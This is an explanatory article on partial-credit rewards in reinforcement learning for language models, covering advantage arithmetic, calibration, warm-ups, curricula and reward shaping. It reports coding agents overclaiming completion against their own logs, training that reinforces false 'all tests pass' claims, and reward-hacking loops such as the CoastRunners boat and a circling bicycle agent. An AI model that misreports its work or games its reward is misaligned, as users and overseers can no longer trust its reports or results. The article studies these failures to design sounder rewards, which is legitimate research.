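# Partial-credit rewards for language models: what they teach, and whether they inflate a model's view of its own success

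## What partial credit is, and the two questions it raises

A partial-credit reward is a score that a language model earns during training for output that is only partly right. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts dates, and the model's program passes eight of ten tests. A binary reward is 1 when the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, so this program earns 0, the same as an empty file. A pass-rate reward is the share of tests passed, so the program earns 0.8. Output that meets every requirement of the task is a full success, and both rewards give it 1.

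Developers turn to partial credit because hard tasks produce few full successes, and a model whose every attempt scores 0 has nothing to learn from. But binary and pass-rate rewards also set different goals. Training raises the model's average reward, which the definitions in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) imply is the probability of full success under a binary reward and the expected share of tests passed under a pass-rate reward. On a task with ten tests, a model that always passes exactly eight averages 0.8 under the pass-rate reward but never fully succeeds. A model that passes all ten on half its attempts and none on the rest averages only 0.5, so the pass-rate reward ranks it lower even though it fully succeeds half the time.

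### How a reward changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and so to each possible output. In reinforcement learning, this probability distribution over outputs is called a policy. Training samples answers from the policy and makes some of them more likely and others less likely, without giving the model a correct answer to copy.

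*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) divides one training step into six stages. The trainer picks a batch of tasks. The policy writes a group of attempts at each one (papers usually call an attempt a rollout). A reward function scores every attempt. The trainer converts the scores into advantages, computes a loss from them, and adjusts the policy's weights. The adjusted policy then writes the attempts for the next step.

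The advantage is an attempt's reward minus the average reward for the same task. Training needs this subtraction because a reward of 0.7 may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. Older methods trained a second network, often as large as the policy, to predict the average. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which averages the rewards of a group of attempts at the same task, so it needs no second network. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call it the workhorse of current training on reasoning tasks with automatic checkers.

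Take four attempts at the date-sorting task, which pass ten, eight, four and two tests.

| Attempt | Tests passed | Binary reward | Advantage, binary | Pass-rate reward | Advantage, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | +0.75 | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| B | 8 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| C | 4 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| D | 2 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The group's average is 0.25 under the binary reward and 0.6 under the pass rate. Attempt A has a positive advantage under both. The binary reward lowers the probability of attempt B, the program that passes eight tests, along with that of the other failures, but the pass-rate reward raises B's probability.

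Now suppose the policy never fully succeeds, and its four attempts pass eight, six, two and no tests. Every binary reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the task contributes nothing to the update. With partial credit, the pass rates average 0.4 and the advantages are +0.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.4, the same four numbers as before. The program that fails two tests is now reinforced exactly as strongly as the correct program was in the other group, because an advantage measures only how an attempt compares with the others in its group. This relative scoring makes partial credit appealing, but it also causes most of its problems.

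GRPO then divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. In the table, attempt A's advantage becomes +1.73 under the binary reward and +1.26 under the pass rate. Dividing never changes an advantage's sign, but it can make small differences large. If four failing programs pass eight, eight, eight and seven tests, the last one ends with an advantage of −1.73, the same size as the advantage of a single success among three failures under the binary reward.

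Researchers disagree about this division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) recommends dropping it because it weights tasks differently depending on their difficulty. For binary rewards, Bay and Yearick proved that the standard deviation sets the size of the whole update. With k successes among G attempts, the update scales with √(k(G − k))/G. This factor is largest when successes and failures split evenly, and zero when all attempts succeed or all fail. The choice may matter less in practice than in theory, at least for small models. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared four variants on a one-billion-parameter model and found final accuracies within four percentage points.

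In the last stage, the trainer raises the probability of tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in attempts with a negative one. A cap, typically about 20 percent up or down, limits how much one step can change any token's probability, and many runs add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. When the reward arrives only at the end, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so the trainer raises or lowers the probability of a useful loop, a pointless comment and a closing sentence such as "all tests pass" together.

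### Where partial credit comes from

Tests are the easiest example to count, but developers build partial credit from at least five sources.

- Tests passed: the pass rate is the plain version, and *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a staged one, with some credit for valid syntax, more for code that runs and produces output, and full credit for passing tests.
- Closeness to the right answer: a search agent can earn an F1 score, which measures how far the words of its answer overlap with those of a reference answer.
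- Correct steps: a process reward model, a second model that scores the individual steps of a solution, can give credit for good reasoning that ends in a wrong answer.
- Rubric items: Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, asked for text that met two constraints, such as starting with a verb, and paid 0.5 for each one met.
- A grader's score: another model judges the whole answer and returns a number between 0 and 1, which becomes the reward.

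A grader can give partial credit without anyone intending it. In one run in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the grading model gave correct answers an average reward of 0.73 and wrong answers 0.41, where an answer key would have given 1 and 0. The wrong answers received partial credit because the grader was uncertain, not because they were partly right.

Rewards also differ in when they arrive. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish rewards given once, at the end of an output, from rewards given after each step or token. A pass rate arrives at the end, however finely it grades. A process reward model scores each step, and in the step-by-step version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward. Training can then raise the probability of early tokens in an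 attempt while lowering that of later ones, or the reverse, which a single final score cannot do.

### Two questions

The question about learning is whether partial credit leads to more full successes. A developer can answer it by training two copies of a model, one with partial credit and one without, and counting full successes on new tasks. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts fully succeeds; pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt. Average training reward is not a substitute, because under partial credit it can rise while full successes stay flat. Shang and colleagues found that partial credit can help or harm, depending partly on what the model could already do.

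The second question is whether partial credit makes a model rate or report its work too highly. Evidence on learning does not settle this, because a model could get stuck on programs that pass eight tests and still describe them accurately. It could also learn to solve far more tasks and still claim success on the ones it fails.

The reward could plausibly affect how a model reports its own success. Suppose attempt B ends with the sentence "The function now handles all cases." Under the pass-rate reward, the attempt has a positive advantage, so training makes that false sentence more likely along with the code. Under the binary reward, the sentence becomes less likely. But the binary reward would reduce the likelihood of an honest "two tests still fail" just as much, because it penalizes everything in a failed attempt. Neither reward depends on whether the sentence is true. The arithmetic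 is therefore a reason to look for an effect on self-assessment, but it does not establish one. Many training tasks also don't require a report.

### What "feeling competent" can mean

People worried about self-assessment sometimes ask whether partial credit makes a model "feel competent". The phrase is usable only if it refers to recordable behaviour: the confidence the model states, how much of the task it claims to have completed, and its decision to stop and submit. None of these is evidence about whether a model experiences anything.

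Stated confidence is the probability of success that a model gives when asked. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected it on 100 software tasks before the work began, at three points during it, and after it was finished. A separate copy of the same model gave the estimates, so they measure how a model judges work of its own kind rather than how a single run judges itself. The researchers defined overconfidence as the average estimate minus the actual success rate. One model that succeeded on 22 percent of tasks gave an average estimate of 77 percent, an overconfidence of 55 points. An estimate made before any code exists is mostly a judgment of the task, while one made afterwards is a review of the result. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), a test for agents that act in a simulated environment, also collects judgments of current progress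 along the same run.

Agents make claims of completion in their final messages, whether or not anyone asked for a probability. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, count a claim as overclaiming when evidence in the agent's own record contradicts it. They gave agents folders of files to review and checked the logs to see whether at least one line unique to each file had reached the model. An agent that skipped a file but reported a complete review had overclaimed, regardless of its intentions or the quality of its findings. *CodeActionBench* (2026) applies the word more broadly, to any claim of success on an attempt that failed, and calls the reverse mistake an underclaim. This broader definition includes honest misjudgments. For example, a robot arm's controller can report success because the camera view hid the error.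 Honest misjudgments also matter to users, but only a claim that contradicts the record shows that the agent had the means to know better. Overstatement accounts for 69.3 percent of the false claims by coding agents catalogued in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026).

An agent also judges its own work when it decides to stop and submit, even if it writes nothing about that judgment. An agent that submits a broken program has stopped too early, and one that keeps working on a correct program wastes money and may break it. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs and scored the intermediate versions of the code with tests the agents never saw. One model typically ran 18 more commands after its own tests first passed. In one of the two software setups, it then submitted the same code it had when those tests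 passed in at least 80 percent of those runs. The model does not seem too easily satisfied, though some of the extra checking may have been sensible, since passing one's own tests does not guarantee correct code.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, measured the closing judgment separately from the work. Their agents moved through simulated houses with only a camera view and had to end each task with a report. Two models brought about the required state in almost the same share of episodes, 40.4 and 39.9 percent. But one model both did this and reported it correctly in 37.1 percent of all episodes, and the other in only 17.4 percent, often because it ran out of steps before reporting. A success rate that requires both the work and the report would have greatly understated the second model's ability to do the work.

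### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. For example, when a calibrated model gives attempts an 80 percent chance of success, about 80 percent of them succeed. Judging stated confidence takes many forecasts, because a single failure after a forecast of 80 percent proves little.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaged over all forecasts. Lower scores are better. Brier (1950) proposed it for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*.

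Suppose a model makes ten attempts and three are full successes. Here are three ways it might have forecast them.

| Ten forecasts | Average forecast minus success rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every attempt | +0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 for every attempt | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 for five attempts, three of which succeed; 0 for the five others, which all fail | 0 | 0.12 |

In the top row, each success adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each failure adds 0.8² = 0.64, for a total of 4.6 over ten forecasts. Forecasting 0.3 every time is calibrated but doesn't help a user choose which programs to trust. The forecasts in the bottom row are also calibrated, and they separate five hopeless attempts from five worth checking. That separation lowers the Brier score, so the score does not measure calibration alone.

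It also doesn't reward exaggeration. If an attempt has a true chance p of success and the model states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The model controls only the squared term, which is smallest when q equals p.

All of this depends on what counts as an outcome of 1, which is easy to get wrong with partial credit. Suppose a model says "80 percent" about the program that passes eight of ten tests. That is exactly the program's pass rate, but as a forecast of full success it is poor, because the outcome is 0 and the forecast adds a squared error of 0.64 to the total. Anyone who asks a model for its confidence therefore has to say whether it should estimate the pass rate or the chance of full success.

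## Deciding whether full success is too rare to learn from

The case for partial credit is strongest on tasks that the model almost never solves, because a group in which every attempt scores 0 has no effect on the policy. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma describes a run in which the model could not do the task at all, and the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps.

On a long task, full success can be too rare to learn from even when the model handles each part well. Suppose a task has 24 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. An average attempt gets about 19 steps right, but only about 0.5 percent of attempts (0.8²⁴) get all 24 right.

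Partial credit can separate failed attempts by how far they got. *SpeechGym* (2026), a training environment for voice agents, adds 0.1 to the reward for each successful tool call (an instruction to outside software, such as a booking system) and subtracts 0.1 for each failed one. Four failed attempts that would all score 0 under a binary reward might then score 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10. Training raises the probability of the first and third attempts because they scored above the average of 0.125. Those attempts had the best record of successful calls, though the calls did not necessarily bring the task closer to completion.

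### How often a group contains a success

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of at least one success, also called pass@G, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^G. With 16 attempts and a success rate of 1 percent, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15 percent. With a success rate of 0.1 percent, it is about 1.6 percent, so about 98 of every 100 groups contain no success to learn from.

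| Success rate of one attempt | Groups of 16 with a success | Groups of 64 | Groups of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 23% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.64% | 2.5% |

*I-SDPO* (2026) points out that at a success rate of 10 percent, nearly one in five groups of 16 attempts still fails completely. Groups in which every attempt succeeds carry no signal either. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability of a mixed group, one with both successes and failures, as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate and G is the group size. This probability peaks at p = 0.5 and is close to Gp when p is very small. *DRIFT* (2026) uses this reasoning to define medium difficulty as a success rate between 20 and 80 percent. In that range, at least 83.2 percent of groups of eight are mixed.

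A low success rate does not rule out a binary reward, because each training step covers many tasks. With 48 tasks and 16 attempts at each, a success rate of 0.1 percent still yields about three successes every four steps. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how rare success can be for a model to still learn, by training models to produce one fixed film quotation. A model with an initial success rate of about 3.5 percent learned the quotation after a 40-step plateau, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5 percent never did. Because the models differed in more than their initial success rates, the experiment does not locate a threshold.

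Clay and colleagues also conclude that partial credit can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never shows, provided the credit is frequent and correct. That condition is easy to meet when the task is to reproduce a quotation, but few practical tasks have as accurate a measure of progress. Their reward used edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the target, and every correction reduces it.

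### DELTA: partial credit as a warm-up

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested partial credit on problems that the starting model could not solve at all. Their collection of programming problems, DELTA, includes puzzles adapted from the 2010 browser game *Manufactoria*. The model had to solve these in a language invented for the collection, so it could not have memorized solutions. A program in this language sorts robots that carry strips of coloured tape. One kind of instruction removes the colour at the front of the tape and routes the robot based on that colour, and another adds a colour at the end. In the puzzle family HAS, the program must accept robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

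The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had a pass@128 of zero on this family of puzzles. The researchers trained it on 742 puzzles and compared three rewards. At each step, they sampled 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Binary throughout | No learning |
| Pass rate throughout | Reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with full successes below 0.01% |
| Pass rate first, then binary | About 450 steps of binary reward with full successes below 1%, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

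Partial credit worked as a warm-up but failed as the final objective. Training on the pass rate brought the policy to a point where it occasionally succeeded fully, which gave the binary reward something to reinforce. At a success rate of 0.01 percent, the 768 attempts in one step would produce a full success about once every 13 steps. Successes this rare could explain the long plateau. They also make the plateau hard to distinguish from failure while it lasts, and waiting it out takes a lot of compute, since 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 high-end processors.

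Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking" and saw it again with a 14-billion-parameter model and on other problems. One of these was a bouncing-ball simulation, which the starting model could sometimes program correctly. They used a binary reward throughout on that problem, so a sudden rise doesn't require a warm-up. A warm-up also doesn't guarantee a sudden rise. On PREPEND, a harder puzzle family, the pass rate rose modestly and levelled off, and full successes stayed at zero.

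A warm-up also helped when success was rare but not absent. On the REGEX family, 100 steps of pass-rate reward made the later binary training faster and steadier. With binary reward from the start, the model improved slowly and sometimes got worse. The comparison has only one training curve per method, and the benefit may not extend to tasks that the model already solves fairly often. On ordinary coding problems, a two-stage reward gave no gain (see "Paying for tests passed").

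The *SecureCodeRL* pilot offers much weaker support. Its staged reward gives 0.6 to any program that runs and prints something, so a program can earn more than half the maximum reward without passing a test. On 20 held-out problems, a model with an extra round of training passed at least one test on one problem, while three comparison models passed no tests.

That single success shows little. It required only one passed test, so the program may have failed the others. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent would also score zero on 20 problems 36 percent of the time. The pilot also left out the comparison that would matter, a model trained with a binary reward.

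### Progressive point matching

A maths problem often has only a final answer to check, rather than the tests that come with a program. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) bases partial credit on a reference solution instead. A language model first breaks the solution into points, such as an intermediate result or a case to rule out, and records which points depend on which. The policy then attempts the problem without seeing the solution. The trainer cuts the attempt into four chunks, and a judge model counts the points reached by the end of each chunk. Each chunk's reward is the increase in that count, so a useful opening can earn credit even if the rest of the attempt makes no progress.

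This scheme could penalize a correct solution that takes a different route. Suppose the reference has four points and an attempt reaches the right answer by another method, matching only the last point. It would get credit for one point, while a failed attempt that followed the reference for the first three would get credit for three. Fu and colleagues therefore count a point as reached once the attempt has reached every point that depends on it. An attempt that reaches the final answer then gets credit for all four.

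They prove that, if some policy can always reach the answer, the policies with the highest reward are the same as under a binary reward. This protects correct solutions that differ from the reference, but it doesn't show whether training will reach such a policy. A plain pass rate has the same property, since only a program that passes every test earns 1, yet training with it still got stuck in DELTA.

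A second proof concerns the signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the average update relative to its random variation. If a task has n points and the policy reaches each with probability p once its prerequisites are met, the ratio for a binary reward shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). Under some conditions on how the points depend on one another, a final reward for the fraction of points reached makes the ratio shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, and rewarding the policy chunk by chunk keeps the ratio higher still.

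The benefit should therefore grow with task length. The researchers tested this by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on generated arithmetic word problems. The table gives success rates after equal amounts of training. Both versions of point matching also include the binary reward.

| Reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
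| Binary | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Points, paid at the end | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, paid by chunk | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Chunk-by-chunk credit was slightly worse than a binary reward on the shortest problems and about twice as good on the longest. At 24 operations, removing the binary reward cut the success rate from 19.1 to 6.3 percent, barely above the starting model. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, cut it from 19.1 to 7.1 percent.

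The hardest test used 382 maths problems that a four-billion-parameter model had failed in all 16 attempts. Training attempts were limited to about 4,000 tokens, and the model never solved a problem within that limit, so every reward came from intermediate points. Tested afterwards with about 16,000 tokens, the model solved 14.8 percent of the problems at least once in eight attempts (pass@8), though a single attempt succeeded only 3.5 percent of the time. Pass@8 was 6.3 percent after training with hints and 2.3 percent after training with a binary reward, the same as before training.

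Partial credit alone was enough here, unlike in the word problems. However, training with a longer limit of about 8,000 tokens gave a slightly lower pass@8 of 12.5 percent. The policy had begun to guess an answer early and stop. On another set of maths problems, where a binary reward already provided some signal, point matching had little advantage. It succeeded on 45.9 percent of single attempts at test problems, against 44.1 percent with the binary reward.

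### Alternatives to try first

Partial credit changes what training rewards. Changing the tasks or the sampling can leave full success as the only goal, so these changes are worth trying before partial credit.

When a model never succeeds at a task, adding easier versions can give it successes to learn from. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, asked a small model to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes. It never succeeded. After they mixed in networks with five branches of five nodes, the model learned the original task from a binary reward alone. Networks with only two branches did not help, because the model learned to check two branches and then answer. Mixing in every available size also worked, so a developer doesn't have to guess the right difficulty.

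In the same study, two kinds of step-by-step partial credit failed. Both rewarded each step according to how much it raised the chance of success, which the researchers estimated by completing the attempt several times from that point. When the policy wrote the completions, none succeeded, so every step received 0. When stronger models wrote them, about half the steps or more received non-zero credit, but the policy still learned nothing and often produced repeated words or characters. Partial credit has to distinguish between failed attempts in a way that leads the policy towards success.

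Adding easy tasks can also slow learning on hard ones. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a binary reward on 256 hard maths problems, and 13.6 percent of its single attempts at them then succeeded. Adding 256 easy problems to the training set lowered this to 8.2 percent, and adding about 1,000 lowered it to 2.2 percent. They attribute the drop to interference, where training keeps improving performance on problems that already earn reward, which hinders progress on the rest. In a small experiment with one easy and one hard problem, the easy problem slowed progress on the hard one much more when the two were unrelated than when they were closely related.

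How closely the tasks are related probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies, since the smaller networks call for the same search method as the large one. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in DELTA. Practice on REGEX puzzles, which involve matching patterns, prepared the model for HAS, but practice on equally difficult number-comparison puzzles did not.

A curriculum introduces harder tasks gradually. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), the starting model succeeded in about 2 percent of episodes on three groups of tasks, in 0.4 percent on a group of longer tasks, and almost never on most tasks in another collection. The researchers trained the model on the first three groups, then added the longer tasks, and finally moved to the two tasks from the other collection that had begun to give the strongest signal.

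In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sorted maths problems by how many attempts, up to 256, the model needed for its first success. In each of three rounds, they trained the model briefly on a few worked solutions to problems near the limit of its ability, then trained it with a binary reward on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points from that of the starting models, whereas ordinary binary-reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. The worked solutions may account for part of the gain.

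Worked hints make a hard task easier without replacing it. Qu and colleagues put the beginning of a reference solution into the prompt, using the shortest excerpt that let the model succeed at least once. They trained on equal numbers of problems with and without hints. On the hard problems without hints, pass@16 was 42.5 percent after this training, 32.9 percent after training without any hints, and 12.4 percent after training the model to copy full reference solutions. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts the length of the excerpt during training to keep the success rate near a target.

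Fu and colleagues found that hints did worse than progressive point matching, but they used one-paragraph hints for every problem instead of choosing a length for each. So their result may understate what hints can do.

Sampling more attempts helps when success is rare, but the compute required grows in proportion. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, it takes 693 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. Changing the advantage formula can let the model learn from groups in which every attempt fails, without partial credit. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group average with a fixed threshold, so that every success has an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. In a failed group, this makes everything the model tried less likely. On average this raises pass@G, the chance of at least one success in G attempts, but the effect shrinks with the success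 rate, so it helps little when the model almost never succeeds.

Skipping groups with no signal saves computation. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a common version, dynamic sampling, which detects groups with identical rewards and replaces them with new samples. But the model learns nothing from a task that is skipped. Qu and colleagues found that a four-billion-parameter model solved fewer than half the problems in one training set when given 32 attempts at each. Skipping would exclude the rest for as long as the model kept failing them.

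### A procedure for choosing

1. Sample at least 128 attempts at each of a representative set of tasks from the starting model, and record the full-success rate for each task. Repeat some of them with a generous length limit, because attempts that run out of room can make an easy task look impossible.

2. Treat zeros with caution. If all 128 attempts at a task fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). Qu and colleagues chose their hard problems because all 128 attempts had failed, yet 0.57 percent of fresh attempts succeeded before any training, and a binary reward then produced large gains.

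3. Calculate the share of mixed groups for each task at the planned group size, using 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, and average over tasks. An overall success rate of 10 percent could mean that every task is learnable, or that the model always solves a tenth of them and never solves the others.

4. Choose a starting point from the table. The boundaries are rough and come from the arithmetic and the experiments above; no experiment has compared them directly.

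| Result on the starting model | First choice |
|---|---|
| Most tasks succeed 20–80% of the time | Binary reward |
| Many tasks succeed 1–20% of the time | Binary reward with larger groups, skipping groups with no signal |
| Most tasks succeed less than 1% of the time, but some successes occur | Related easier tasks or hints; then a short partial-credit warm-up if progress is still slow |
| No successes on nearly all tasks | Related easier tasks or hints; if neither is available, a warm-up with the pass rate or points on a reference solution |

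5. During a warm-up, track full successes separately from the reward. When the partial-credit reward levels off, sample a large number of attempts again. If some fully succeed, switch to a binary reward and allow for a long plateau. If none do, as on PREPEND, change the tasks.

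## What partial credit does to the strategy a model learns

Partial credit can keep a model from full success in two ways. It can give a higher reward to a strategy that never fully succeeds than to one that often does, so that more training moves the model further from the goal. Training can also stall on half-right answers even when full success earns the highest reward. A reward that avoids one problem can still cause the other.

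### When a strategy that never succeeds pays best

Suppose a model can approach a family of programming tasks in two ways. Strategy A is to write a general solution, which passes every test on 60 percent of attempts and none on the rest. Strategy B is to handle only the ordinary cases, which passes 70 percent of the tests on every attempt.

| Reward | Average for A | Average for B | Better paid |
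|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.60 | 0 | A |
| Pass rate | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| Pass rate squared | 0.60 | 0.49 | A |

Training favours the strategy with the higher average reward. If a large group of attempts is split evenly between the two strategies, its average reward under the pass rate is 0.65, so a successful A attempt has an advantage of +0.35 and a failed one −0.65. A attempts average −0.05, while every B attempt gets +0.05. Training therefore makes B more likely, even though B never produces a fully correct program and A's successes get the largest advantage.

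Squaring the pass rate reverses this because it leaves 0 and 1 alone and lowers everything in between. The correction is a weak one, though. The average advantages become +0.055 for A and −0.055 for B, compared with +0.3 and −0.3 under the binary reward. Squaring also fails if B passes 90 percent of the tests, because 0.9² is 0.81, still well above 0.6. In that case it would take the fifth power to put A ahead. (For the squared reward in practice, see "Paying for tests passed".)

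A separate bonus for full success works better. If the reward is the pass rate plus 1 for passing everything, A averages 1.2, and a strategy that never fully succeeds cannot average more than 1. But A loses this guaranteed lead when it succeeds less than half the time. At a success rate of 20 percent, A would average 0.4, and B would again score higher, at 0.7.

The reversal can happen only where no strategy within the model's reach is reliable. A strategy that always fully succeeds earns the maximum under all of these rewards, which is why the guarantee for progressive point matching assumes that some policy can always reach the answer. On hard tasks that assumption may stay false for a long time. Strategy A might improve with practice until it succeeds more than 70 percent of the time, when it would earn more than B under the pass rate too, but a model that has already moved to B gets little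 practice at A.

Whether B is the worse strategy depends on what the output is for. A translation with 70 percent of its sentences correct has some value, and a pass-rate reward might rank the strategies as a user would. But a payroll program that gets 30 percent of cases wrong may be worth nothing.

### The bicycle and the boat

Researchers ran into this problem long before they trained language models with partial credit. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because on every lap it earned reward while riding towards the goal and lost none while riding away.

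*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Four positions lie in a row, followed by the goal. Every move loses 1 point except the last, which earns 100. The direct route from the first position therefore earns 97 points, and each detour of one step back and forth loses 2. If the agent also gets a 3-point bonus whenever it makes one of the three forward moves before the last, the direct route earns 106, but a step forward and back now gains 1 point (+2, then −1). One more detour always adds to the agent's total, so it never has a reason to finish.

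The agent in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) found a similar loop in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

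DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's points as a shaping reward that changed the best strategy. Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to speed up the learning of a final goal. The bicycle example fits this definition exactly, but the boat example fits it more loosely because its points came from the game's own scoring rather than from a bonus the researchers designed.

A language model agent that gets credit for every successful tool call could likewise accumulate reward by repeating an easy call. Rewarding the pass rate of the finished program rules out such loops, because the reward is given only once. But it can still give strategy B the highest reward, and the theory that explains the bicycle example also explains why.

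### Which bonuses are safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses leave the best strategy unchanged whatever the task. Their rule uses a potential, written Φ(s), which assigns a number to every state s the agent can be in. For a programming agent, the state could be its current code and the potential the share of tests that this code passes. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

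γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the trainer multiplies rewards for each step of delay. With γ = 1, rewards are not discounted and the bonus is the change in potential. An agent whose code goes from passing five of ten tests to passing eight earns 0.3, and it loses 0.3 if its next edit breaks three tests.

Over a whole attempt, the bonuses telescope. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. The discounted sum of its bonuses is

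[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does the term for every other intermediate state, so only the first and last potentials remain. The first is the same for every strategy because all strategies start from the same state. If the last is too, the bonus adds the same constant to every strategy and cannot change their ranking.

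Klassen repairs the bicycle example in this way, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal. A forward move between positions still earns a bonus of 3, but a backward move now subtracts 3. A step forward and back gives a total reward of -2, as it did without any bonus, and every route from the first position to the goal earns a total bonus of 9.

The same reasoning works from any point in an attempt. If the potential is 0 at the end, the bonus lowers every policy's expected future reward from state s by the same amount, Φ(s). It therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, not only which one is best. This matters in practice because training rarely reaches the best possible policy.

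Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any other bonus for moving between states can make an inferior strategy optimal, except one that only multiplies all rewards by a positive constant. They traced well-known failures of shaping to bonuses of these other kinds. Such a bonus can still be harmless on a particular task, as rewarding only forward moves would be if the bicycle could not turn round.

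The theorem leaves the choice of potential open, and a good choice estimates how much reward is still to come. One of the paper's test tasks resembles partial credit for completed steps. An agent on a grid had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag.

### Credit that has to be paid back

The sum above still contains γⁿΦ(sₙ), the discounted potential of the state in which the attempt ends. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies this term as the one that can change which policy is best, because attempts can end in different states. It credits Grześ (2017) with the solution of setting the potential to 0 at every end state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives this rule, calling it a standard sufficient condition for leaving the best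 policy unchanged.

For partial credit, the rule means an agent loses the credit it earned for unfinished work if the attempt ends there. Suppose a programming agent writes one version that passes five tests out of ten, then one that passes eight. It can submit the second version or keep going until all ten pass. With γ = 1, its rewards are as follows.

| Event | Submits with 8 passing | Continues to 10, then submits |
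|---|---|---|
| First version passes 5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Second version passes 8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Third version passes 10 | – | +0.2 |
| Submission returns the potential to 0 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Binary reward | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 0 | 1 |

Partial credit on the final output is not taken back when the agent fails to finish. The first agent keeps its 0.8, so stopping short is rewarded, and a strategy that reliably stops at 0.7 (strategy B) can score higher than one that finishes 60 percent of the time (strategy A). If the credit were taken back, strategy B would average 0 and strategy A 0.6, as under the binary reward.

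However, adding the repayment would not improve the pass rate. When each attempt receives a single total score, the totals in the table equal the binary rewards, so if every attempt in a group failed, they would all score 0 again and the model would learn nothing from them.

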